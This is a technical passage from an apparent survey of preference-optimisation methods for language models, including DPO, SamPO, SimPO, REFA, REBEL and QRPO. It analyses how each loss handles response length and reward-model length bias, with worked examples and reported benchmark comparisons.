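The DPO loss itself may add to the verbosity that biased labels cause. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, argue that the loss depends on length because the log-ratio of a response is a sum over its tokens. In their account, DPO overestimates the reward when the chosen response is longer than the rejected one, underestimates it when the chosen response is shorter, and learns more from the overestimated pairs.

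The SamPO method randomly samples tokens from the longer response so that both responses contribute the same number of tokens to the margin. The invented numbers below show the effect at a beta of 0.1.

| Average log-ratio per token, chosen and rejected | Tokens, chosen and rejected | Margin under DPO | Expected margin under SamPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.02, +0.01 | 300, 100 | +0.5 | +0.1 |
| +0.02, +0.01 | 100, 300 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
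| −0.01, −0.02 | 300, 100 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| −0.01, −0.02 | 100, 300 | +0.5 | +0.1 |

The difference per token is the same in every row, but only SamPO gives every row the same margin. The direction of DPO's error depends on whether training has made the two responses more or less likely. Matrenok and colleagues point out that training on pairs often makes both less likely, because the loss depends only on the difference between them. In that case, DPO underestimates the margin when the chosen response is longer, which is the opposite of what Lu and colleagues describe.

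The last step of their argument also has a problem. The strength of the update is β · σ(−m), which falls as the margin m rises, so a pair whose margin is overestimated gets less weight. A longer response does contribute more terms to the gradient, one for each token. Summing over tokens therefore makes DPO sensitive to length, but it doesn't always favour longer responses.

To test their account, Lu and colleagues took two sets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. The chosen response was always longer in the first set and always shorter in the second. They trained a 13-billion-parameter Tulu 2 model on each set and averaged its accuracy over five benchmarks. DPO reached 51.0% on the first set and 40.6% on the second, compared with 49.7% for the starting model. Most of the loss came from an instruction-following test, where accuracy fell to 6%. With SamPO, the averages were 50.8% and 49.7%.

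SamPO used the same labels, so the recovery on the second set must come from the change to the loss. The collapse under DPO is harder to interpret. The shorter response always wins in that set, so a policy trained on it may write too little to follow instructions, even if the loss treats long and short responses symmetrically.

Lu and colleagues then compared SamPO with other methods, including SimPO, which the next part of this section explains. For Tulu 2 and Llama 3, the table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. For the dialogue and summary data, it gives a 2.8-billion-parameter model's win rates over its starting point, with GPT-4 as the judge. Lengths are in tokens.

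| Method | Tulu 2 13B | Llama 3 8B | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.0%, 262 | 22.9%, 421 | – | – |
| DPO | 15.0%, 372 | 23.2%, 422 | 74.5%, 250 | 61.0%, 54 |
| DPO with length penalty | 13.4%, 250 | 27.4%, 377 | 69.0%, 246 | 58.1%, 47 |
| SimPO | 7.8%, 336 | 31.3%, 375 | 78.9%, 15 | 33.3%, 32 |
| SamPO | 17.6%, 339 | 32.0%, 375 | 82.8%, 113 | 65.7%, 70 |

SamPO has the highest win rate in every column. Human annotators judged 78.2% of a 72-billion-parameter model's answers acceptable after SamPO training, compared with 72.0% after DPO. SamPO doesn't always shorten responses, though, and its summaries were longer than DPO's. Ordinary DPO left the length of Llama 3's answers unchanged, so the doubling that Park and colleagues observed doesn't always occur. Lu and colleagues think Llama 3 was more stable because Meta had already trained it with both RLHF and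 DPO.

It is also unclear how much of SamPO's advantage comes from removing the token count. Lu and colleagues tried a variant that averages the log-ratio over each response's tokens and multiplies the difference by the mean length of the two responses. On Tulu 2, this variant had a length-controlled win rate of 14.5%, slightly below DPO's. In expectation, SamPO computes the same difference of averages but multiplies it by the length of the shorter response. For responses of 100 and 300 tokens, the variant multiplies by 200 and SamPO by 100. SamPO thus gives smaller margins to pairs with very unequal lengths, and its random sampling adds noise. SamPO must have done better than the variant because of one of these differences or by chance.

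### Averages instead of sums: SimPO

SimPO goes further and drops the reference model. Its reward for a response is the average log-probability per token, multiplied by beta, and its loss for one pair is

−log σ((β/|y_c|) · log π(y_c|x) − (β/|y_r|) · log π(y_r|x) − γ).

The constant γ is a target margin. Meng and colleagues recommend a β of 2 to 2.5 and a γ of 0.5 to 1.5. Here β only sets the scale of the reward, and the loss has no penalty for drifting away from the starting model.

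SimPO leaves out the reference model mainly because a policy generates text according to its own probabilities, not their ratio to a reference model's. In almost half of the training pairs where DPO's implicit reward ranked the chosen response higher, the policy still gave that response a lower average log-probability than the rejected one. Leaving out the reference model also cut training time by about 20% and memory use by about 10%.

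Without a reference model, the choice between a sum and an average matters a great deal. Consider two responses to one prompt:

| Response | Tokens | Average log-probability per token | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 20 | −0.8 | −16 |
| Long | 100 | −0.5 | −50 |

The short response has the higher total log-probability, and the long one has the higher average per token. A log-probability is never positive, so additional tokens can only lower the total. If the long response is chosen and the loss uses totals, the policy has to close a 34-nat gap before it ranks the pair correctly, and it can do so by raising the probability of long text in general. With averages, the long response already leads by 0.3 nats per token. DPO doesn't start with this gap, because it subtracts the reference model's log-probability, so the implicit reward starts at zero for responses of any length.

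When Meng and colleagues removed the averaging from SimPO, the policies produced long, repetitive text. The length-controlled win rate fell from 21.5% to 11.9% for one Mistral model and from 32.1% to 19.1% for another. This version, which used sums instead of averages, also ranked pairs wrongly when the chosen response was shorter, whereas SimPO gave the chosen response a higher reward at every difference in length.

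Meng and colleagues also measured the rank correlation between length and average log-probability on new responses. It was 0.82 for SimPO trained on summed log-probabilities, 0.59 for DPO, and 0.34 for standard SimPO, which was about the same as the starting model. They warn that this correlation doesn't predict how long a policy's answers will be. DPO had a higher correlation than standard SimPO, but its answers were about as long or slightly shorter.

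Much like DPO, SimPO treats near-ties the same as clear wins, because its target margin, γ, is the same for every pair. With a β of 2 and a γ of 1, the chosen response needs a lead of 0.5 nats per token to reach the target. The loss keeps falling past that point, so unlike IPO's target, γ doesn't stop the margin from growing. Setting γ to zero lowered the two length-controlled win rates to 16.8% and 30.9%. Raising it helped the policies rank new pairs correctly, but raising it too far made their answers worse.

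### What averaging leaves in place

Averaging stops the reward from growing or shrinking just because a response has more tokens. It doesn't change the labels, so if the chosen responses are usually longer, a policy can still learn to write longer responses.

The simplified policy that only decides when to stop makes this visible. Let q be its probability of stopping after each token. Raising the log-odds of stopping by a small amount changes the log-probability of an n-token response by 1 − n · q times that amount. The difference between the chosen and the rejected response, with lengths n_c and n_r, is therefore

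−q · (n_c − n_r) with sums, and 1/n_c − 1/n_r with averages.

When the chosen response is longer, both DPO and SimPO make the policy less likely to stop. DPO sums the log-probabilities of the tokens, so a difference of 100 tokens has the same effect at any length. SimPO averages them, so the effect depends on the difference in 1/|y|, where |y| is the response's length in tokens. That difference is 0.005 for responses of 100 and 200 tokens but only 0.00009 for responses of 1,000 and 1,100. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) shows that the factor 1/|y| also carries over to SimPO's gradient, so each token of a long response counts for less than each token of a short one.

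SimPO also weights pairs unequally from the start. In the example with 20 and 100 tokens, with a beta of 2 and a γ of 1, the weight σ is 0.60 if the long response is chosen and 0.83 if the short one is. If each is chosen half of the time, the policy learns to stop sooner. If the long response is chosen 80% of the time, its higher frequency more than offsets its lower weight, and the policy learns to write more.

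*IRPO* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares these losses. Its own method, also called IRPO, resembles SimPO but replaces the fixed γ with a margin that a trained classifier estimates for each pair. The paper tests this method with and without averaging. The table gives the average length of answers on AlpacaEval 2, in characters. The first model was trained on the original UltraFeedback pairs. The others were trained on their own responses to the UltraFeedback prompts, after a reward model scored the responses and the best was paired with the worst.

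| Method | Mistral-Base 7B | Mistral-Instruct 7B, PairRM scores | Llama-3-Instruct 8B, PairRM scores | Llama-3-Instruct 8B, ArmoRM scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 924 | 1,596 | 1,899 | 1,899 |
| DPO | 1,712 | 1,721 | 1,921 | 2,000 |
| DPO with length penalty | 1,408 | 1,679 | 1,900 | 1,966 |
| IPO | 1,444 | 1,930 | 1,978 | 1,832 |
| SimPO | 1,942 | 2,074 | 1,800 | 1,795 |
| IRPO, sums | 3,297 | 3,476 | 2,240 | 2,187 |
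| IRPO, averages | 1,635 | 2,332 | 1,721 | 1,720 |

Averaging shortened IRPO's answers by 21% to 50%. Without averaging, IRPO won more comparisons on three of the four models, but its length-controlled win rate was higher on only one, by 0.1 points, so much of what the judge rewarded was evidently length.

Even so, SimPO more than doubled the length of Mistral-Base's answers and made them longer than DPO's. It made Llama 3's answers shorter. How a loss that averages over tokens affects length therefore depends on the starting model, the pairs and the settings, which Jang and colleagues tuned for each method.

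The last column is the most relevant to whether preference pairs bring back a length bias that was corrected in the scores, because ArmoRM's scores include a correction for verbosity. DPO's answers were 5% longer than the starting model's, and SimPO's were 5% shorter. These changes are small, and the column has no method trained directly on the scores for comparison. Average length also may not reveal a length bias. Matrenok and colleagues found that one persisted in SimPO policies even though SimPO shortened responses overall.

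### Ending responses too early

Averaging can also make responses too short. Lu and colleagues' SimPO policy wrote answers averaging 15 tokens on the dialogue data. Where the preferred response offered to provide some links, the policy replied only "Sure!" GPT-4 still preferred its answers to the starting model's 79% of the time. Some of its summaries were ungrammatical, and those won only 33% of comparisons. Lu and colleagues kept most settings the same across methods, so better tuning might have prevented this.

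In *REFA*, Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024) describe a shortcut that could produce such responses. They conjecture that, for some coherent responses, the average uncertainty per token falls as the text gets longer, and they observe this trend in UltraFeedback with two language models. A shorter response then tends to have a lower average log-probability. Since lowering that average for rejected responses reduces the loss, a model could do so by ending poor responses early instead of learning what is wrong with them.

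Training on a fixed set of pairs can change how likely the model is to stop at each point, but it can't shorten the rejected responses in the set. In the simplified policy, lowering the average log-probability of a rejected response makes the model stop sooner if that response is longer than 1/q tokens, the policy's average length, and later if it is shorter. The shortcut is more plausible when developers repeatedly sample new responses and train on them, because a tendency to stop early then affects the next set of pairs.

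REFA counters the shortcut by acting on the end-of-sequence token, the special token with which a model ends its response. For each response it adds to the loss the penalty

λ · P(end after |y| tokens) · max(0, L − |y|),

where L is the length of the longest response to the same prompt and λ sets the strength. If the responses have 100 and 300 tokens, only the shorter one incurs a penalty. At the λ of 0.00005 that Gupta and colleagues found best in one experiment, it can't exceed 0.01.

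The penalty applies to chosen responses as well as rejected ones, so the model also becomes less likely to stop at the end of a good, concise answer. Gupta and colleagues found that answers grew longer as λ increased and that a moderate value gave the best results, so too strong a penalty can make answers too long.

With a Llama 3 model trained on its own responses, REFA had a length-controlled win rate of 49.7%, against 44.7% for SimPO. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, because REFA used four responses per prompt instead of two, and the SimPO figures came from Meng and colleagues, who chose their pairs with a different reward model. After three rounds of sampling and training, REFA's length-controlled win rate was 52.2% and its plain win rate was 60.3%, which suggests that its answers were longer than the baseline's.

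Gupta and colleagues also describe two penalties for controlling length directly. One makes the end-of-sequence token more likely where the training responses end, which shortens answers. The other discourages stopping before a chosen number of tokens and encourages it afterwards. As they strengthened the second penalty, average length approached that number, but enforcing the target strictly made the answers worse.

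## Training on the scores themselves: REBEL and quantile-based fitting

DPO, SimPO and IPO treat narrow and clear wins the same. REBEL and QRPO instead compute a target from the scores, REBEL for each pair and QRPO for each response. Both use least squares to fit the policy to the formula for the optimal policy, but they handle the partition function Z(x) differently, which determines how much of the information in the scores they use to train the policy.

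### Fitting score differences

For the optimal policy, a response's score equals its implicit reward plus β · log Z(x). Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, look for a policy that brings the two sides of this equation as close together as possible. They cancel log Z(x) as DPO does, by taking the difference between two responses to the same prompt. The loss for one pair is

[r(x, A) − r(x, B) − m]²,

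where m is the margin between the implicit rewards of A and B. Either response can have the higher score, because swapping them only reverses the sign inside the brackets.

Each REBEL training step raises the probability of A relative to B with a strength of 2β · (r(x, A) − r(x, B) − m). At a β of 0.1, this strength starts at 0.01 for a pair whose scores differ by 0.05 and at 0.0002 for a pair whose scores differ by 0.001. DPO starts at 0.05 for both. REBEL's update shrinks to zero when the margin m reaches the score difference and reverses if the margin overshoots, whereas DPO keeps widening the margin.

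Gao and colleagues designed REBEL to run in rounds. In each round, the current policy is the reference model and writes one response in each pair, while the other comes from the same policy or a fixed dataset. They report that models trained with REBEL summarised Reddit posts better than those trained with PPO or DPO. Matrenok and colleagues run REBEL for only one round with a fixed reference model, so it can train on the same stored responses as DPO.

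Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, independently derived the same squared loss and used it on stored data. They call it distillation because the policy learns to reproduce the score differences of a separate reward model. The developer can compute all the scores once before training, and the reward model can be much larger than the policy. In their experiments, distillation did better than DPO and IPO when the preference data were biased.

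They also point out that IPO is a special case of REBEL's loss. If the chosen response scores 1 and the rejected one 0, the loss for a pair becomes (1 − β · h)², where h is the difference between the two log-ratios. Apart from a constant factor, this is IPO's loss with β equal to 2τ. Binarising the scores therefore turns REBEL into IPO. Comparing the two on the same scored pairs would show the effect of binarisation alone, whereas comparing REBEL with DPO also changes the shape of the loss.

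### What a score difference leaves out

REBEL keeps the size of the gap between two scores but not their level. Scores of 0.25 and 0.05 give the same target as scores of 0.95 and 0.75. At a β of 0.1, the log-ratio of the higher-scoring response should exceed the other's by 2. Log-ratios of +1 and −1 meet this target, and so do −9 and −11. In the second case, the policy has made both responses much less likely, and the lost probability has gone to responses that may not be in the training data.

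Fisch and colleagues prove that minimising the loss gives the optimal policy if the data cover every possible response. The level is then fixed, because the policy's probabilities must add up to one. With only two responses per prompt, that requirement hardly constrains their level. The same is true of DPO, which also lacks a finite target. In a simplified setting where each response appears in only one pair and has its own parameter, Fisch and colleagues show that a policy minimises the DPO loss if it gives the rejected responses a probability of zero and the chosen ones any probability above zero. Nearly all of the probability can end up on text outside the dataset. REBEL's finite targets rule out a probability of exactly zero, but both responses can still become less likely together.

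Matrenok and colleagues make the related objection that a loss based on differences starts by raising the probability of one response in a pair and lowering that of the other, even when both are better or both are worse than what the policy usually writes.

### The scale of the scores

Multiplying all scores by ten multiplies REBEL's targets by ten, so a β that suits one reward model may be much too large or too small for another. Matrenok and colleagues tried β values of 0.000001, 0.0001 and 0.01 for REBEL on chat prompts. On programming problems, where scores differ by about ten times as much, they tried 0.0001, 0.01 and 1.

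Suppose two responses differ by 0.02 points, about half of what their Llama policy gained in average ArmoRM score under REBEL. The target difference between the log-ratios is 2 nats at a β of 0.01, but 20,000 nats at the smallest of these values, 0.000001. At that β, even if training has moved the log-ratios 100 nats apart, the margin is only 0.0001, or 0.5% of the score difference, so the update has hardly weakened. REBEL then keeps increasing the preference for the higher-scoring response until training ends, much like DPO but with larger updates for larger score gaps.

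The scale of the scores can also vary from prompt to prompt. If a reward model spreads its scores widely on programming questions and narrowly on requests for advice, the squared loss depends mostly on the programming questions. This is reasonable if the wider gaps reflect larger differences in quality, but not if the reward model is noisier on those questions.

### QRPO: making the partition function computable

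QRPO keeps the equation for a single response. Its starting point is the loss

[r(x, y) − β · log Z(x) − β · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))]²,

which sets a target for each response separately but requires a value for log Z(x). An earlier method, DRO, trains a second network to predict this value alongside the policy. Matrenok and colleagues change the reward so that they can calculate it exactly.

The partition function Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's responses to prompt x, so it depends only on the distribution of their scores. For example, if the scores are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, log Z(x) is μ/β + σ²/(2β²).

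But a developer doesn't know the distribution for each prompt, and small errors in estimating it shift the targets a lot. If σ is 1 and β is 0.1, the second term is 50. Overestimating σ by 10% raises the term to 60.5, which shifts the target log-ratio of every response to the prompt by 10.5 nats.

QRPO avoids the problem by replacing each score with its quantile reward, the share of the reference model's responses that score no higher:

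R_q(x, y) = P(r(x, y′) ≤ r(x, y)), with y′ drawn from the reference model.

For the reference model's own responses, this quantity is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the original scores. A response has a quantile reward of at most 0.3, for instance, if its score is among the lowest 30%, which by definition happens 30% of the time. The same holds for any other value. The average of exp(R_q/β) is then an integral over the interval from 0 to 1:

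Z_q = ∫₀¹ exp(t/β) dt = β · (exp(1/β) − 1).

This value is the same for every prompt. Substituting it gives the QRPO loss:

[R_q(x, y) − β · log Z_q − β · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))]².

The uniform distribution requires scores that rarely tie. For scores with only a few possible values, such as pass or fail, Matrenok and colleagues derive another formula that uses the estimated frequency of each value. On programming problems, they scored each solution by the share of tests it passed, partly to avoid having so few possible scores.

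### A worked example

When β is 0.1, Z_q is 0.1 × (e¹⁰ − 1), or about 2,203, and β · log Z_q is about 0.77. The target log-ratio of a response is therefore (R_q − 0.77)/0.1. Responses that score above the 77th percentile of the reference model's responses become more likely, and the others less likely.

| Quantile reward | Target log-ratio | Target probability relative to the reference model |
|---|---|---|
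| 1.00 | +2.3 | 10 times |
| 0.91 | +1.4 | 4 times |
| 0.77 | 0 | Unchanged |
| 0.50 | −2.7 | 1/15 |
| 0.45 | −3.2 | 1/24 |
| 0.00 | −7.7 | 1/2,203 |

If the policy met all these targets, 90% of its responses would come from the top 23% of the reference model's distribution.

In one of Matrenok and colleagues' preference datasets, the chosen responses have an average quantile reward of 0.91 and the rejected ones 0.45. QRPO doesn't need the pairing, but the pairing lets us check whether training moves each group in the right direction. At a β of 0.1, the chosen responses ended up more likely than under the reference model and the rejected ones less likely, although the chosen responses also became less likely at first. Matrenok and colleagues attribute this initial drop to the rejected responses, which are further from their targets and so have larger gradients. The policy at first generalises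 from them to all the responses in the dataset.

The threshold rises as β falls, to about 0.95 at a β of 0.01 and 0.99 at 0.001. At these values the average chosen response lies below the threshold, and both chosen and rejected responses became less likely in training. QRPO can therefore make good responses less likely, as DPO often does. Unlike DPO, QRPO sets a specific target for each response, and whether that target is positive depends on β.

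Matrenok and colleagues nevertheless got their best chat results with a β of 0.0003. At that value, the target for a median response is about −1,660 nats, which no real training run will reach. The policy improves only because it lowers the probability of bad responses more than that of good ones, and the probability it removes happens to go to better text. Matrenok and colleagues observed that policies trained with such small values improved quickly and then deteriorated sharply, and they advise against this setting for models that must handle many kinds of tasks.

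### What quantiles discard

A quantile reward measures how a response ranks among the reference model's responses, but not how far its score is above theirs. Suppose the reference scores range from 0.14 to 0.16 on one prompt and from 0.05 to 0.25 on another. A response that scores higher than 90% of them has a quantile reward of 0.9 on either prompt. Moving from the median to that level might raise the score by 0.008 on the first prompt and 0.08 on the second, but QRPO sets the same targets for both.

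QRPO therefore doesn't use the full numerical score. As with binarised scores, a length correction has an effect only if it changes a ranking, here the training response's rank among the reference responses. Ranks still reflect a large score gap between two responses better than a single preference label does, provided enough reference responses score between them.

QRPO also loses the original gaps between scores, which complicates Matrenok and colleagues' conjecture that binarisation explains the greater length bias of DPO and SimPO. Those gaps can't explain QRPO's low length bias, so any benefit can come only from the information that ranks preserve.

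QRPO also gives the same quantile reward of 1 to every response that beats all of the reference model's responses, even if one is far better than another. Matrenok and colleagues acknowledge that quantiles become less informative once the policy has clearly surpassed the reference model, and they suggest training in rounds with an updated reference model. They show that N rounds at a given β lead to the same optimal policy as one round at β/N, if the reward stays the same. Quantile rewards don't meet this condition, because they change when the reference model is updated. At a β of 0.1, each round can make the best responses up to ten times more likely, so two rounds can make them up to 100 times more likely, compared with 20 times for a single round at 0.05.

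A developer can reshape the quantile reward by applying a function f to it. The partition function is then the integral of exp(f(t)/β) from 0 to 1, which a computer can evaluate even when it has no closed form. With f(t) = log t, for example, the optimal policy matches drawing 1/β + 1 responses from the reference model and keeping the best. Another choice of f gives the rewards a normal distribution, which widens the gaps near the top and bottom. But f is the same for all prompts, so it can't restore the difference between prompts with large score gaps and prompts with small ones.

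Keeping the original score gaps may not produce a better policy. Matrenok and colleagues compared the methods on LeetCode programming problems, where the score is the share of tests passed, so a score gap has a clear meaning. Solutions passed 32.7% of tests on average after QRPO, 30.2% after DPO, 26.1% after REBEL and 22.3% after SimPO, compared with 20.9% for the starting model. REBEL is the only one of these methods that uses the original gaps, yet it did worse than DPO. The results varied by one to two points between repeated evaluations, and the researchers did not repeat the training, so the order of the methods is uncertain.

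### How many reference responses are needed

Computing an exact quantile would require scoring every possible response, so QRPO estimates it by sampling n responses from the reference model before training and taking the fraction that score no higher than the training response. This estimate is correct on average and has a standard deviation of √(q(1 − q)/n), where q is the true quantile.

| Reference responses | Standard deviation at q = 0.5 | Standard deviation at q = 0.95 |
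|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| 20 | 0.11 | 0.05 |

With one reference response, the quantile reward is 1 if the training response scores at least as high and 0 otherwise. This is a binary comparison, much like a preference label, but the reference response is drawn at random, so the average reward over draws is the true quantile. A least-squares fit estimates this average, so the noise doesn't bias it.

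Suppose two training responses to a prompt have true quantiles of 0.62 and 0.60. Under QRPO, their quantile rewards differ only if the reference response scores between them, which happens in 2% of draws. Otherwise both get a 1 or both get a 0. For quantiles of 0.91 and 0.45, the rewards differ in 46% of draws. How often the rewards differ therefore reflects the size of the gap in ranks, whereas DPO would label a clear winner every time in both cases.

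This depends on the policy learning averages instead of individual labels. The developer draws the reference responses once, so a given prompt has the same reference response throughout training, and the noise averages out only across similar prompts. Matrenok and colleagues make one pass through the data, which leaves the policy little opportunity to memorise the noise.

With a single reference response and a very small β, the first update is much stronger for responses that lose to the reference than for those that beat it. At a β of 0.001, the threshold is 0.993. A winning response has a reward only 0.007 above the threshold, while a losing one has a reward 0.993 below it, so the first update is about 140 times as strong for the losing response. Matrenok and colleagues used one reference response in their main experiments on Magpie-Air, a collection of prompts with responses from a stronger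 model, and tried values of β between 0.0003 and 0.003. In those runs, QRPO initially learned mainly from responses that scored below the reference.

Matrenok and colleagues also varied the number of reference responses on Magpie-Air. The trained policy's average ArmoRM score rose steadily with more reference responses when the reference model wrote the training responses. With training responses from the dataset, one or three reference responses were enough for nearly the best result. They explain that most of the dataset's responses lie in the upper tail of the reference model's scores, where more samples add little. This is consistent with the formula for the standard deviation, which gives less noise for quantiles near 1.

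The best source of training responses also depended on β. At β = 0.1, the reference model's own responses gave better results than the dataset even when there were only a few reference responses, and the lead grew as more were used. At β = 0.003, the dataset gave the highest scores of all, and the reference model's own responses came close only with a large number of reference responses.

The sampled responses need to represent what the reference model would write. In early experiments, Matrenok and colleagues sampled them with settings that favour the most probable tokens. The scores were less varied and the trained policies were worse.

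### How a biased score reaches the policy

Neither REBEL nor QRPO removes a length bias from the scores it trains on. Suppose that the scores and lengths of the reference model's responses to a prompt are jointly normal, with a correlation of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 150 tokens for length. If a policy favours responses only according to their scores, its average length increases by 15 tokens for each standard deviation its average score rises. With a β of 0.1, QRPO's optimal policy raises the average score by about 1.5 standard deviations, so its responses become a little over 20 tokens longer on average. REBEL's optimal policy lengthens responses equally if its β is set to give the same gain in score.

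REBEL and QRPO differ when the bias is concentrated in a few responses. Suppose a reward model badly overrates one long response, scoring it six standard deviations above the average. With β set as in the previous example, REBEL's optimal policy makes this response about 2,600 times more likely. QRPO's optimal policy makes it at most ten times more likely, because its quantile reward can't exceed 1.

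QRPO is more vulnerable to length bias on prompts where all responses score about the same. Suppose residual length bias adds 0.002 points to a long response that would otherwise score at the median.

| Standard deviation of the reference scores | Increase in target log-ratio, REBEL at β = 0.01 | Increase in target log-ratio, QRPO at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

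REBEL adds the same amount on both prompts. QRPO adds much more on the first, where the scores are close together, because even a small bonus moves the response past many others. If the reference responses are equally good and their scores differ only because of length, their quantile rewards still range from 0 to 1, while REBEL's targets would be close to zero.

QRPO can also learn from a length that both responses share. Suppose the reference model usually answers a prompt in 200 tokens, and both training responses have 400 tokens and score above the threshold. QRPO makes both more likely, so the policy learns to write more. REBEL trains only on the difference between them, so their shared length cancels out. QRPO's behaviour is desirable if the longer answers are really better, but if they owe their high scores to length bias, the policy can learn that bias even from two equally long responses.

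### QRPO in Apertus, with length normalisation

*Apertus* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, describes a modified form of QRPO in a full training pipeline. The developers sampled ten reference responses per prompt and also used them as training data, together with responses from other models. For each prompt, they selected responses that scored close to the best or the worst. QRPO trained on each selected response individually, while DPO used the same responses as pairs. The two methods performed similarly on the 8-billion-parameter model, and QRPO did better on the 70-billion-parameter one. The Swiss AI Initiative developed Apertus and also supported the work on QRPO, so this test is not entirely independent.

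Apertus also uses the fact that QRPO needs only ranks. For most prompts, the scores came from Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model trained on 26 million preference pairs. For controversial topics, another language model rated each response from 1 to 9 on how well it followed a charter of principles, then ranked the five best by comparing them in pairs.

Length normalisation replaces β with β/|y|, where |y| is the number of tokens in the response, everywhere in the loss, including the partition function. The developers set β to 5, so β/|y| averaged about 0.03. They found that it consistently improved downstream performance for both QRPO and DPO.

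Its effect on length depends on the quantile reward. With β at 5, the threshold is about 0.85 for a response of 100 tokens and 0.945 for one of 400 tokens. A response with a quantile reward of 0.91 therefore becomes more likely if it is short and less likely if it is long. At a quantile reward of 1, however, the long response gains more, becoming up to 80 times more likely, compared with up to 20 times for the short one.

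The report says that dividing β by length in every term keeps the partition function correct and consistent. A calculation that isn't in the report suggests that this isn't always true, because the formula for Z_q assumes one β for all responses to a prompt. If β varies with length, the target probabilities still add up to one if the quantile rewards are uniformly distributed among the reference responses of each length, meaning that scores don't depend on length. In that case, the targets also leave the share of long and short responses unchanged.

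If long responses tend to score higher, normalisation doesn't remove the bias. Suppose half of the reference model's responses have 100 tokens and half have 400, scores are normally distributed at each length, and the overall correlation between score and length is 0.1. The normalised targets then raise the share of long responses from 50% to about 60%. Ordinary QRPO with a β of 0.03 gives nearly the same share.

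The better results with normalisation may come from spreading the changes more evenly over tokens. For a response with a quantile reward of 0.45, ordinary QRPO at a β of 0.03 sets a target of about −15 nats at any length, which is −0.15 nats per token for 100 tokens but only −0.04 for 400. With normalisation, the targets are −0.08 nats per token for 100 tokens and −0.10 for 400, so they require similar changes to the model's token probabilities in short and long responses.

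## Does training on scores reduce length bias? The direct comparison

If length bias returns because binarisation discards the size of score gaps, DPO and SimPO should show more of it than REBEL and QRPO when all four train on the same scores. Matrenok and colleagues found this pattern when they compared the four methods. But the policies they compared also differed in other ways, and some of their other measurements don't fit the pattern.

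### The experiment

The comparison started from two models that could follow instructions but had not yet been trained against a reward, an 8-billion-parameter Llama and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral. The prompts came from two collections, Magpie-Air and UltraFeedback. Magpie-Air has 98,000 training prompts. A stronger Llama model wrote five responses to each, ArmoRM scored them, and the collection includes the best and the worst. UltraFeedback has about 61,000 prompts. The chosen response to each is the one GPT-4 rated highest, and the rejected response is a random pick from the other three.

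The researchers tested each method in six setups, combining two starting points with three sources of training responses. The model either trained with the method directly or first learned to imitate the chosen responses. The training responses were either the dataset's own, the best and worst of six that the model generated, or two of those six picked at random. Testing three learning rates and three values of beta in each setup took 54 runs per model and dataset, or 216 runs for chat. Another nine runs on programming problems brought the total to 225 trained models per method.

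ArmoRM supplied the scores for REBEL and QRPO in all the chat runs. Its scores also determined the labels for DPO and SimPO, except in runs on UltraFeedback's original pairs, where the labels came from GPT-4's ratings.

Each run made one pass through the data and saved five checkpoints. For each way of preparing the data, the researchers kept the checkpoint with the highest average ArmoRM score on validation prompts. They shortlisted those with nearly the best score, narrowed the list to those with nearly the best length-controlled score, and chose the one with the highest ordinary score.

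The length analysis covers only these selected policies. Each policy answered a set of test prompts, and the researchers plotted the implicit reward of each answer against its length, measured in standard deviations from the reference model's average for that prompt. In the main result, for Llama on Magpie-Air, the fitted line rises for DPO and about as steeply for SimPO, although SimPO's responses were the shortest of the four methods. REBEL and QRPO show little or no trend.

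Their explanation is that binary labels lose the signal in ArmoRM's corrected scores. This is only a conjecture, because they didn't test changing the target from a score to a label while keeping the loss the same.

### Long responses despite a flat slope

A policy with a flat line can still write long responses. In the main comparison, both REBEL and QRPO wrote longer responses than SimPO. The AlpacaEval results also give an indication of length, because a plain win rate well above the length-controlled one suggests that a policy writes more than GPT-4 does. The table gives the plain rate minus the length-controlled rate, in percentage points.

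| Method | Llama, Magpie-Air | Llama, UltraFeedback | Mistral, Magpie-Air | Mistral, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +6.0 | −5.1 | +7.7 | +0.2 |
| SimPO | +0.4 | −7.8 | +5.9 | −4.0 |
| REBEL | −0.8 | −1.7 | +5.8 | +4.0 |
| QRPO | +5.9 | +15.8 | +2.2 | −2.1 |

In the main comparison, the gap between plain and length-adjusted win rates is practically the same for QRPO as for DPO. On average, QRPO has the largest gap and SimPO the smallest. For Llama on UltraFeedback, QRPO won 65.6% of comparisons before length adjustment and 49.8% after, by far the largest gap in the table. The plain win rates have standard errors of up to 1.8 points, so many of the smaller differences mean little. Still, the table shows no evidence that training on scores makes answers shorter.

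ArmoRM's scores are grounds for a similar doubt about REBEL. The difference between a policy's ordinary score and its length-controlled score estimates how much length contributed. In the main comparison, length contributed an estimated 0.0048 for REBEL and 0.0039 for DPO, or 17% and 13% of each policy's gain over its starting point. REBEL's scores varied by about 0.001 between evaluations, so the two contributions are roughly equal. The estimate is ambiguous because the difference is also positive when a policy writes less than the reference model and gets higher scores for its shorter responses.

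For QRPO the difference was −0.0033, so the adjustment raised its score. QRPO's win rates suggest that it wrote more than the reference model. If so, its longer responses must have scored lower than its shorter ones, and the adjustment offset that effect. Before the adjustment, QRPO (0.1972) and SimPO (0.1976) scored about the same.

### QRPO's targets were binary too

On Magpie-Air, QRPO used one reference response per prompt, so its quantile reward was always 0 or 1. If a binary target were enough to bring back length bias, QRPO should have shown that bias here.

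A weaker version of the conjecture survives. Because the reference response is drawn at random, QRPO can still learn something about the size of gaps in rank by averaging over many prompts, whereas DPO can't. If so, the problem with DPO's labels is that they are deterministic, and choosing them at random, with probabilities that depend on the score gap, could be enough to fix it.

QRPO's loss also works very differently from DPO's at the selected policy's beta of 0.0003. QRPO's first update is about 410 times as strong for a response that loses to the reference response as for one that beats it.

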